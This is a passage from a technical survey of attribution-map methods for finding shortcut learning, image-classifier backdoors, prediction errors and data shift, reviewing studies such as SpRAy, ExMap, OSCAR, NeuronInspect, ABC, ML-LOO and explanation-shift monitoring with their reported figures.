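*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy on images with known spurious features. Most of its datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, split evenly between two classes. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of images, leaving ten exceptions per class. In the asymmetric versions, one class had equal numbers of images with each value of the feature, and the other had ten exceptions. The follicle dataset was larger and kept its natural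 imbalance.

The researchers used SpRAy to divide each class by the spurious feature. This gives four groups per dataset, such as smiling faces with a bold watermark. The table shows the lowest and highest share of correctly assigned pictures in any SpRAy group.

| Task | Spurious feature | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 81.8–100% | 98.4–100% |
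| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0–99.4% | No usable groups |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital | 72.7–99.6%, one class only | 64.5–99.8% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | No usable groups | No usable groups |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 63.4–96.5% (natural imbalance) | – |

The value of 20% means that SpRAy put 30 pictures into the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. This is surprising because SpRAy's original success was with a watermark, the tag on the horse pictures. But that tag was either present or absent, whereas every portrait had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

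Even these figures are probably optimistic. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers tried many settings and drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also knew which feature they were looking for. The background brightness of the squares, for instance, separated more clearly when they took attributions from the sixth layer than from the twelfth. An auditor who did not know about the feature would have had little reason to prefer one plot to the other.

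However, SpRAy may have found other shortcuts in some of the cases counted as failures. In the tissue samples, it grouped pictures by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and in the portraits it often grouped them by background colour. The network may have used these features, but the researchers had no labels to check whether it did. The study therefore measures how well SpRAy finds one particular shortcut, which is harder than finding any shortcut.

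The study also tested whether the groups were good enough to repair the networks. Four of the repair methods require group labels:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high loss.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it.
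- RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction.

The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It alters each picture until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If a bolder watermark changed the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the teacher disagrees, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

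The next table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in percent, for only the five datasets where SpRAy gave usable labels. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is with true group labels and the second is with SpRAy's.

| Data | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
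| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |
| Average | 63.7 | 69.6 / 65.7 | 71.0 / 70.2 | 77.6 / 74.3 | 79.1 / 75.8 | 85.0 |

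On average, using SpRAy's labels reduced the methods' accuracy by 1 to 4 points, but every method still improved on the original networks. Small differences mean little, because the researchers chose the final networks using validation sets, most of which had only two pictures from each rare group. The risk of using SpRAy's labels is clearest for RR-ClArC on the follicles, where accuracy was 68.8%, lower than before the repair.

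CFKD did best overall, but it relied on a teacher to judge the altered pictures. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. In practice, it would have to be a person who knows the subject.

### Retraining on clusters of maps

Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer reported more success with a similar approach in *ExMap* (2024). Their method computes LRP maps for the validation pictures and clusters them all together, using the eigengap to choose the number of clusters. It then combines clusters with class labels to form pseudo-groups, so two clusters and two classes give four pseudo-groups. DFR or another repair method can use these in place of true groups.

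The table gives worst-group accuracy. GEORGE is an earlier method that clusters a network's internal features instead of its maps. The last three columns all use DFR for the repair.

| Data | Spurious feature | Before repair | GEORGE | ExMap | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
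| Coloured digits | Colour | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| Cars | Background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| Cars | Object beside the car | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

ExMap came close to the results with true groups, but little of the gain depended on attribution maps. GEORGE achieved 85% to 98% of ExMap's improvement without them. The maps made a larger difference when the background and the object beside the car were both spurious. On cars where both were unusual for the class, accuracy was 69 points below average before the repair, 63 points below with GEORGE, 31 with ExMap and 14 with true groups.

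Chakraborty and colleagues call ExMap unsupervised because it needs no group labels. It still needs the class label of every validation picture, both to form the pseudo-groups and to retrain the network. The validation data must also contain some exceptions to the shortcut, such as landbirds over water, because otherwise there is nothing to balance.

ExMap helped with blond hair, but the reproducibility study found no usable groups for the same task, possibly because it deliberately left only ten exceptions in a class. The two also used different standards, as the reproducibility study checked whether the clusters matched gender, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues judged theirs mainly by the accuracy of the retrained network. Clusters that only partly match gender could still make the retraining data more balanced.

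Better accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the clusters correctly identified the shortcut. ExMap also does not show whether a network has learned a shortcut, because it could produce pseudo-groups for a sound network too.

### Shortcuts that form no cluster of their own

Clustering depends on differences between maps, so it can miss a shortcut that the network uses on every picture of a class. If every cat picture has a watermark in the same corner, the cat maps may form one tight group, with the largest eigengap after the first eigenvalue. The sound deep network's horse maps had the same pattern, so a single group shows only that the network treats the pictures alike.

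Real shortcuts are rarely so uniform. The Fisher vector classifier recognised almost all boats by the water at the bottom of the picture, yet Lapuschkin and colleagues list boats among the classes that SpRAy identified. This is possibly because boats and people cover the water in different places and receive negative scores, so the maps still vary.

For a uniform shortcut in a fixed place, averaging the maps may work better than clustering them. The classifier's average boat map was brightest along the bottom, while the deep network's was brightest near the centre. Lapuschkin and colleagues also divided the average positive score outside the object by the average inside it, and boats stood out by this ratio too. Computing the ratio requires a box around every object. With the average map, someone still has to decide that a model shouldn't rely on the bottom of the picture to recognise a boat.

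A shortcut whose position varies between images causes the opposite problem, because maps that reflect the same rule no longer resemble each other. Suppose each map's scores sum to one. If two maps each have their whole score in a single cell on a tag, but the cells differ, the Euclidean distance between them is $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. A map that spreads its score evenly over ten cells of a horse is only $\sqrt{1+1/10}\approx1.05$ from either of them, so each tag map is closer to the horse map than to the other tag map.

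SpRAy split the source tag on the horse pictures into two groups, probably because resizing put it in different places in upright and wide pictures. Two groups are easy to recognise as the same tag, but a tag that could appear anywhere might produce scattered maps instead of clusters. Attributions to a network's internal units can help, because a unit may respond to a tag wherever it appears. The reproducibility study used such attributions, although the best layer depended on the dataset.

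Many clusters are harmless. A sound network might produce separate groups for horses seen from the side and from the front. One plotting method in the reproducibility study also tended to split large groups into pieces with no particular meaning. Even a clear cluster, such as the one for hurdles, may reflect a cue that is acceptable for some tasks. SpRAy can reduce thousands of maps to a handful of examples, but a person still has to know what the task is and test whether the suspicious feature changes the network's prediction.

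### Comparing across models and classes

When every picture of a class shows the same fault, the auditor needs a comparison from outside the class. The OSCAR method from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, described earlier, compares the suspect network's ranking of image regions with those of a balanced network and a network that predicts a sensitive attribute. In the most skewed data, very few training pictures broke the correlation between class and attribute, so the shortcut was nearly uniform.

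OSCAR also shows where the evidence lies. Let $z_{\text{suspect},r}$ and $z_{\text{attribute},r}$ be what remains of region $r$'s rank in the two networks after the balanced network's ranking has explained what it can, in units of standard deviations. The region's contribution is

$$\text{RCS}(r)=z_{\text{suspect},r}\,z_{\text{attribute},r},$$

and the sum over regions is proportional to the partial correlation. A high positive value marks a region that both networks rank unusually high or unusually low. When the researchers weakened the influence of the implicated regions at test time, the gap between groups shrank, which suggests that the regions did matter to the network.

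Besides the attribute labels and the two extra networks, OSCAR requires balanced training data, which can be hard to find. The portrait collection had only 1,374 blond men for training, although the design required 2,500. The pictures must also line up, so that a region shows roughly the same part of the face or body in every picture.

OSCAR's summary across pictures would probably work poorly for the horse tag. Suppose there are 64 regions, and the corner with the tag ranks first in a fifth of the pictures and is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 64 in the rest. Its median rank would be about 24, compared with about 32 without the shortcut. OSCAR is better suited to a shortcut that affects nearly all pictures, while clustering works better when only a minority are affected.

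*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) instead compares classes within a single network. It looks for backdoors that an attacker plants by adding a small trigger to some training pictures and giving those pictures the same wrong label. The auditor has only pictures without the trigger.

For each class, the method takes the gradient of that class's score on the clean pictures, keeping only positive contributions. It then computes three features from the resulting maps $M_1,\dots,M_k$:

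$$f_{\text{sparse}}=\lVert M\rVert_1,\qquad f_{\text{smooth}}=\lVert\nabla^2 M\rVert_1,\qquad f_{\text{persist}}=\lVert T(M_1)\oplus\dots\oplus T(M_k)\rVert_1 .$$

The first adds up the scores in a map. The second is large when scores change abruptly between neighbouring pixels. For the third, $T$ marks the pixels above a threshold, and $\oplus$ (exclusive or) compares the marks across pictures. Huang and colleagues expect all three to be low for the attacker's target class, because its maps should highlight the same small, compact area in every picture.

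A weighted sum of the three gives each class $y$ a value $f_y$. The anomaly index is its distance from the median class, divided by the typical distance:

$$a_y=\frac{|f_y-\operatorname{med}(f)|}{\operatorname{med}_{c}\,|f_c-\operatorname{med}(f)|} .$$

The method flags a class if its value is below the median and its normalized index is above 2. On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the index was 3.64 for a trigger of one pixel and between 6.05 and 6.67 for larger ones, and the method identified the right class each time. It took less than a tenth as long as Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger.

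The index for the clean digit network was 1.77, not far below the threshold. One clean network is too few to estimate a false alarm rate. The first two features depend on the size of the gradients as well as their pattern, so a class whose gradients are small everywhere could be mistaken for an attacker's target.

A natural shortcut would leave the same trace only if it were small, stayed in one place and belonged to one class among many. It would also have to be strong enough to affect the gradient on pictures that do not contain it. An attacker can ensure that strength, because nothing else in the altered pictures supports the wrong label. A natural spurious feature usually appears alongside a core feature, so the network may rely on both. The horse tag comes close to meeting these conditions, since it was small, affected one class of 20 and could change the network's prediction from car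 to horse when added to a picture of a car.

The watermarked cats do not meet these conditions. With two classes, both values are equally far from the median, so the index before normalization is always 1 and can never exceed the threshold. The method would probably also miss water behind boats, because a large background area should raise the features instead of lowering them. If every class has its own shortcut, as in Hidayat's digits with matching backgrounds, no class stands out. A class that the network has learned correctly could also stand out, such as a traffic sign it recognises by one small symbol in a fixed position.

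## Predicting errors and poor calibration on single inputs

Clustering and class comparisons are ways to find faults in a model as a whole, but a doctor or driver usually wants to know whether a particular prediction is wrong. The simplest label-free signal is the model's confidence, which comes with every prediction and takes no extra computation. An attribution map helps here only if it reveals errors that confidence does not.

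### Removing the features behind a prediction

Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), proposed a measure for people who have a trained model but no training data, labelled examples or second model. It changes the features that matter most and checks whether the prediction holds. With a baseline of zero, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of every feature $x_j$, for example with Integrated Gradients.
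2. Give each feature the probability $P_j=|A_j/x_j|\,/\sum_k|A_k/x_k|$.
3. Make many copies of the input, setting features to zero at random with these probabilities.
4. Report the share of copies for which the predicted class stays the same.

If 17 of 20 copies keep their class, the attribution-based confidence (ABC) is 0.85. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's value by an average gradient, so dividing by the value in step 2 recovers that gradient. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the feature. Sampling by sensitivity is more efficient than sampling at random, because random changes to an image would mostly alter pixels that do not matter.

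One example is a photograph of a sailing boat with a patch designed to make the network classify it as a banana. When Jha and colleagues masked the pixels with the highest attributions, the label often went back to the right kind of boat. Masking the original photograph in the same way did not change its label.

For a network that reads handwritten digits, flagging every input with an ABC of 0.85 or lower would catch 81% of clothing pictures and 74% of pictures from notMNIST, a collection of letters, but would also flag 30% of ordinary digits. ABC also fell as Jha and colleagues rotated the digits and accuracy dropped, and it was low for most images that an attacker had altered. However, these tests mainly compare whole datasets. A digit classifier is wrong about every clothing picture, so flagging clothing shows that ABC can detect unfamiliar inputs, not that it can separate right from wrong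 predictions on familiar ones.

They did not test a planted shortcut, but the watermark model shows what would probably happen. On a watermarked cat, masking the watermark changes the answer to "dog", so ABC is low even though the original answer was right. On a cat without a watermark, the model answers "dog" because the corner is empty. Setting pixels to zero can remove a watermark but cannot add one, so the model answers "dog" for every copy and the wrong answer gets an ABC of 1. ABC would therefore be highest on the errors that the animal shelter would encounter.

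### The spread of scores under attack

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used attributions to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause an error. Their leave-one-out method is occlusion of one pixel at a time, applied to the predicted class's probability:

$$\phi_i(x)=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{(i)}),$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image with pixel $i$ set to zero and $c$ the predicted class. They then take the interquartile range of the scores, which is the 75th percentile minus the 25th. This range was larger for most attacked images than for natural ones.

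Doubling every attribution score doubles the interquartile range but leaves the attribution entropy unchanged. The range is large when many pixels can each change the output, as one would expect near a decision boundary. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into such unstable regions.

The range alone failed against attacks that also make the network very confident. The full detector therefore adds the ranges for units in the network's middle layers and combines them all with a logistic regression, trained on 1,000 natural images and an attacked version of each. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was between 0.981 and 0.999 across six attacks. Even with a high AUROC, the detector can miss most attacks when few false alarms are allowed. For one network on CIFAR-100, the AUROC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.958, but a threshold that flagged 1% of natural images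 caught only 7% of the attacked ones.

The success of these methods against attacks gives little reason to expect them to detect shortcuts. An attacker makes the smallest change that works, which often leaves the image near a decision boundary, where the prediction is unstable. A photograph with a familiar watermark may lie far from any boundary. The interquartile range is also insensitive to small features. If the watermark covers 12% of the pixels, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment, and the other pixels score zero, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both zero, so the range is zero. Training the combined detector also requires examples of the attack, so training one for a shortcut would require images known to trigger it.

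### Detectors trained on known errors

A second network can also learn what the maps of wrong predictions look like. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) did this for a network that sets the steering angle from a camera image. The second network received the first one's attribution map for each frame and learned to predict the steering error, which is the difference between the first network's angle and a reference angle. It therefore trained on labelled failures. The training maps came from a weakly trained driving network, because an accurate one would have made too few errors to learn from.

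They counted an error above five degrees as unsafe and compared this predictor with one trained on the camera images.

| Steering angle | Unsafe cases caught from maps | Unsafe cases caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

Attribution maps helped most on gentle bends, but Mohseni and colleagues do not report how often the predictor raised false alarms. A predictor that raises more alarms will usually catch more failures. The driving network's error also grew with the sharpness of the bend, so a predictor could score well just by recognising bends. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) similarly trains a classifier on features of attribution maps to distinguish correct from incorrect object outlines.

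ThirdEye, another method for driving, doesn't need labelled failures. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes it as scoring each attribution map by its average pixel value or by how badly an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, reconstructs it. The autoencoder version needs trusted data to learn what normal maps look like, and computing maps while driving takes a lot of processing time.

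*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) detects errors from the size of an explanation, which is the number of pixels in a set that is enough to guarantee the network's answer. On handwritten digits and traffic signs, this worked about as well as using the network's confidence. The test used 500 right and 500 wrong predictions for each task, but errors are usually much rarer. If 10 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, a detector that catches 90% of the errors and flags 10% of the right answers raises 108 alarms, of which only 9 are correct.

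### X-rays from a new hospital

The most direct test of an error warning is in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026). They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. One was a DenseNet, a convolutional network, and the other was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each network decided 303,768 times whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart.

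Their map statistic, anatomical enrichment, is the share of attribution inside the chest region $R$ divided by the share of the image that $R$ covers:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,/\sum_{u}L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\text{image}|},$$

where $L(u)$ is the score at pixel $u$. A uniform map gives 1. If 90% of the attribution falls in a region that covers 60% of the picture, $E$ is 1.5. The statistic needs an outline of the chest, which a separate network supplied.

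Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false positives. The table shows how well two signals separated true from false positives for the DenseNet. The margin, used here as the measure of confidence, is the distance between the network's output and its decision threshold. The last column gives the change from adding enrichment to a detector that already used the margin and the agreement between the network's outputs on the original and mirrored images. Chapagai and colleagues fitted this detector to labelled NIH cases.

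| Hospital | AUROC of margin | AUROC of enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, enrichment had an AUROC between 0.522 and 0.536. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

Enrichment was informative about errors in Hanoi, but adding it to the detector made the detector worse there. At NIH, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for the other signals, so the detector's weight on enrichment was negative. In Hanoi the relation was reversed. Adding enrichment did not clearly help even when the detector was refitted to labelled Hanoi cases. Keeping the half of the DenseNet's reports with the largest margin lowered the share of false positives in Hanoi from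 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50%.

Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Some findings produce more concentrated maps than others, and the hospitals differed in which findings the network reported and how often it was wrong about each. Within a single finding, enrichment was close to chance at both NIH and Hanoi.

The general failure occurs because a confident false positive results from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive.

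Enrichment did help with findings that the networks missed, raising the AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and external site, but only after refitting with local labels. Chapagai and colleagues tested only this statistic, so their results do not rule out others, such as entropy or disagreement between attribution methods.

### Combining attributions with labelled examples

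If the meaning of an attribution map changes between settings, labelled examples from the new setting may reveal what it means there. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) tested this on language models. It uses "calibrating" to mean predicting whether each answer is right, rather than matching confidence to accuracy.

Their main model answered questions about a passage and was trained on SQuAD. For a new dataset, they computed LIME scores for every word and summed the scores by word type, such as all proper nouns in the question. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 500 labelled examples to predict whether the model was right. They compared it with a forest that had the same information about the words and the model's confidence but no attributions. They repeated the experiment with a second model, trained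 to judge whether one sentence implies another.

| New data | Confidence alone | Forest without attributions | Forest with attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with a misleading sentence added | 62.6% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| TriviaQA | 67.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| HotpotQA | 63.1% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| QNLI | 50.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MRPC | 57.0% | 71.8% | 73.6% |

The values are accuracies at predicting whether the model was right. Attributions added one or two points on most datasets but nearly seven on the first. That dataset appends a sentence that shares many words with the question but contains a wrong answer, which misleads models that match words instead of understanding the passage. This is good evidence that attributions can reveal when a model is using a shortcut, if labelled examples of the resulting errors are available.

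It is less clear whether such a detector works on kinds of error it has not seen. Ye and Durrett scored each method's ranking of answers by the area under a curve of answer quality against the share of questions answered. On the misleading passages, a forest trained on TriviaQA scored 69.3, slightly worse than confidence at 70.9. When they trained the forest on a mixture of TriviaQA and ordinary SQuAD questions and tested it on a mixture of ordinary and misleading ones, it scored 90.9, against 85.0 for confidence. That forest may have been better at separating ordinary from misleading passages than at telling which misleading ones would cause an error.

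Anyone with 500 labelled examples and access to the model's weights could also retrain the model on those examples. On the misleading passages, retraining gave an area of 92.7, compared with 83.9 for the forest trained on the same dataset. *CATfOOD* (2023) extended Ye and Durrett's method to attention- and gradient-based attributions and added features that represent the meaning of the most important words.

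### A language model and 300 patients

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) compares the attributions of two models that predict acute kidney injury from a table of hospital data. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. With a few worked examples in its prompt, Qwen was right for 68.3% of 300 patients, while XGBoost was right for 82.3%.

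Qwen also stated a confidence and listed the five features that mattered most. Dasula and colleagues measured how far this list differed from XGBoost's five highest SHAP scores:

$$\text{ADS}=1-\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, so 0 means the same order and 2 the reverse. They then trained a calibrator on cases labelled by whether Qwen was right. Its inputs were this score, three other measures of agreement between the lists, both models' confidences and the difference between the confidences.

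| Reliability estimate | Expected calibration error | AUROC for Qwen's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's stated confidence | 0.254 | 0.533 |
| Logistic regression | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| XGBoost calibrator | 0.080 | 0.710 |

The fall in calibration error from 0.254 to 0.080 provides little information about attributions. Qwen stated a confidence of about 0.937 for nearly every patient but had an accuracy of 0.683, and this gap of 0.254 accounts for the original error. Assigning every patient a confidence of 0.683 would remove the error without identifying any wrong predictions. The logistic regression came close to doing this, with the lowest calibration error but an AUROC near chance.

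The AUROC of 0.710 is more interesting, but Dasula and colleagues do not report how the calibrator performs without the attribution measures. A simpler signal, whether Qwen agreed with XGBoost, would have done at least as well. According to their counts, both models were right for 196 patients, only XGBoost for 51, only Qwen for 9 and neither for 44. The task has two possible answers, so the models agreed whenever both were right or both were wrong. Predicting that Qwen was right only when it agreed with XGBoost would have been correct for 247 patients, or 82%, compared with 77% for the calibrator, and would have given an AUROC of about 0.75.

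Qwen's attributions are also self-reported, so they may not describe what influenced its answer. When XGBoost's top features were added to the prompt without worked examples, Qwen largely copied them into its own list. The overlap between the two lists rose from 0.145 to 0.658, but Qwen's accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%.

### How a shortcut can be well calibrated

The idealised watermark model was perfectly calibrated until the watermarks disappeared. Training tends to produce the same pattern when the shortcut is imperfect. If a model uses only a watermark that gives the right label with probability $q$ in training, and assigns probability $p$ to that label, its expected cross-entropy loss is

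$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. Training therefore pushes the model's confidence towards the shortcut's real success rate. If the watermark is later right with probability $q'$, the confidence remains $q$ and the calibration error becomes $|q-q'|$. As with the studio and the shelter, the attribution map of a given picture does not reveal the change.

Most models also use core features. Suppose an animal's shape is right 80% of the time and the watermark 95%, their errors are independent, and the classes are equally common. If each feature is coded as 1 or −1 according to the class it suggests, the best classifier adds up the evidence as log-odds:

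$$f(x)=\ln(4)\,x_{\text{shape}}+\ln(19)\,x_{\text{watermark}} .$$

The model always follows the watermark, but is less confident when the shape disagrees. The table shows what happens if the watermark later predicts the correct label only half the time.

| Features | Confidence | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy after the shift | Attribution entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.987 | 98.7% | 80% | 0.90 |
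| Conflict | 0.826 | 82.6% | 20% | 0.90 |

On familiar data, the expected calibration error is 0. After the shift it is 0.41, because each row then accounts for half the cases. Confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.8 both before and after the shift. Attribution entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 in both cases because it is the same for every input. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the two features scores of $\pm\ln 4$ and $\pm\ln 19$, and entropy is computed without the signs. The signs would show when the features conflict, but in this example confidence already does.

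Chapagai and colleagues saw a similar difference between ranking and absolute values. At Stanford, the DenseNet still ranked X-rays well for fluid in the lungs, with an AUROC of 0.83, but at the threshold chosen at NIH it detected fewer than 1% of cases. They also cite work by Mamun and colleagues in which the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable at a new site while calibration got worse.

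None of these studies directly tests whether attribution entropy predicts calibration error. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) measured attributions and calibration in three sizes of the language model Llama 2. The models often relied on different words and differed in calibration, but the study did not test whether one difference predicted the other.

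The available observations disagree on whether errors come with concentrated or scattered attribution. Jha and colleagues observed that wrong decisions on unfamiliar and attacked inputs often depend on a few features with high attribution. In brain scans, *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that attention tended to scatter or miss the tumour when the network was wrong. The network's output was already uncertain in these cases, so the maps may have added no information beyond that uncertainty. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) examined the related question of how many glimpses of an image a network needs to classify it correctly. Images with more scattered attention needed slightly more glimpses, but the relation was too weak for reliable prediction.

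A direct test would have to compare predictions with the same confidence. Suppose 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 90 are right, so the model is well calibrated at that level. If 48 of the 50 predictions whose attribution maps have the lowest entropy are right, but only 42 of the other 50, entropy adds information that confidence lacks, and a user could adjust the two groups' confidence to 0.96 and 0.84. Estimating these two values requires labelled predictions, and the values could change or even swap at another hospital.

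## Monitoring attributions after a model is deployed

Once a model is in use, the correct labels may arrive late. A lender, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower repaid. In the meantime, the operator can compute attributions for a batch of recent inputs and check whether they still look like those from before deployment. Most work on this kind of monitoring uses tabular data, where each column gets an attribution score.

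### Explanation shift

Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed comparing whole distributions of attributions. Let $\mathcal{S}(f,D)$ be the distribution of the Shapley values that model $f$ produces on dataset $D$, with one value per feature for each input. An explanation shift occurs if

$$\mathcal{S}(f,D_{\text{new}})\not\sim\mathcal{S}(f,D_{\text{train}}),$$

where $\not\sim$ means that the distributions differ. The method measures the difference in four steps:

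1. Compute Shapley values for held-out inputs from the training distribution, and mark each row 0.
2. Compute Shapley values for the new inputs with the same model, and mark each row 1.
3. Train a second classifier on some of the rows to predict the mark from the Shapley values.
4. Measure its AUROC on the remaining rows. A value near 0.5 means no detectable shift, and higher values mean a larger one.

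This AUROC measures how easily old and new attributions can be told apart, not how often the model is wrong. At 0.9, the attributions differ clearly, but every new prediction could still be right. The method needs trusted data as a baseline but no labels for the new inputs.

Unlike monitoring the inputs, monitoring attributions raises no false alarm when a feature the model ignores changes. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $a_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $a_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its mean, so a feature with zero weight always has a Shapley value of zero. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, confirmed this with a target that depended on two features but not on a third. When they added 1 to every value of the third, a statistical test found a change in the inputs but not in the attributions. The test also found no change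 in the predictions, so monitoring those would have avoided the false alarm too.

Attributions can also change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. Suppose a model correctly adds two features, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the features swap ranges, the sums have the same distribution, but each feature's Shapley values change. An explanation shift detector would flag this change even though the model's predictions are still correct.

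### How well the signal follows a shift

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compared explanation shift with other signals in two experiments. One gradually increased the correlation between two artificial features without changing either feature's distribution. The other trained models on US income data from white respondents and then added a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The table gives the correlation between each signal and the size of the shift. NDCG, which commercial services use, compares feature rankings.

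| Signal | Correlated features | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Attribution ranking (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, second classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, second classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

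Explanation shift did well throughout, but the Wasserstein distance, computed from the predictions alone, did almost as well. This distance measures how far one distribution must move to match another. The experiments measured how closely each signal followed the shift, not whether the model became less accurate.

In a more realistic test, Mougan Navarro trained models on 2014 census data from California and applied them to 2018 data from other states and Puerto Rico. For the task of predicting whether a young adult had stayed at the same address for a year, the detector's AUROC was below 0.70 everywhere except Puerto Rico, where citizenship contributed most to the difference. An operator could use these contributions to decide which column to investigate.

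The AUROC also depends on which model and detector are used. For one fixed shift in the income data, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across combinations, so a threshold for one combination may not suit another. Even if nothing has changed, the AUROC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04 with 100 test rows from each period, but by only 0.002 with 50,000. With that many rows, an AUROC of 0.51 would be strong evidence that something had changed, but not that the change was harmful.

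The claims for the method have become more modest. The 2022 paper presented explanation shift as a better indicator of lost accuracy than changes in inputs or predictions. The 2023 version and Mougan Navarro's thesis both state that it cannot predict a loss of accuracy. In particular, it cannot detect concept shift, where the inputs stay the same but their relation to the right answer changes. In one example in the 2022 paper, attributions did reveal a concept shift, but this involved comparing the original model with another trained on the new labels.

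### What commercial services compare

Cloud providers use simpler comparisons. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, from Amazon's cloud division, describes a score based on the ranking of features, called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). If $a(f)$ is a feature's average attribution in training, $f_i$ the feature ranked $i$th in training and $f'_i$ the one ranked $i$th in live data, then

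$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)} .$$

The NDCG score is 1 if the ranking of features by attribution is the same in live data as in training, and AWS raises an alert if the score is below 0.90. In AWS's example, a college admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. In live data, the order reverses and the score falls to 0.69.

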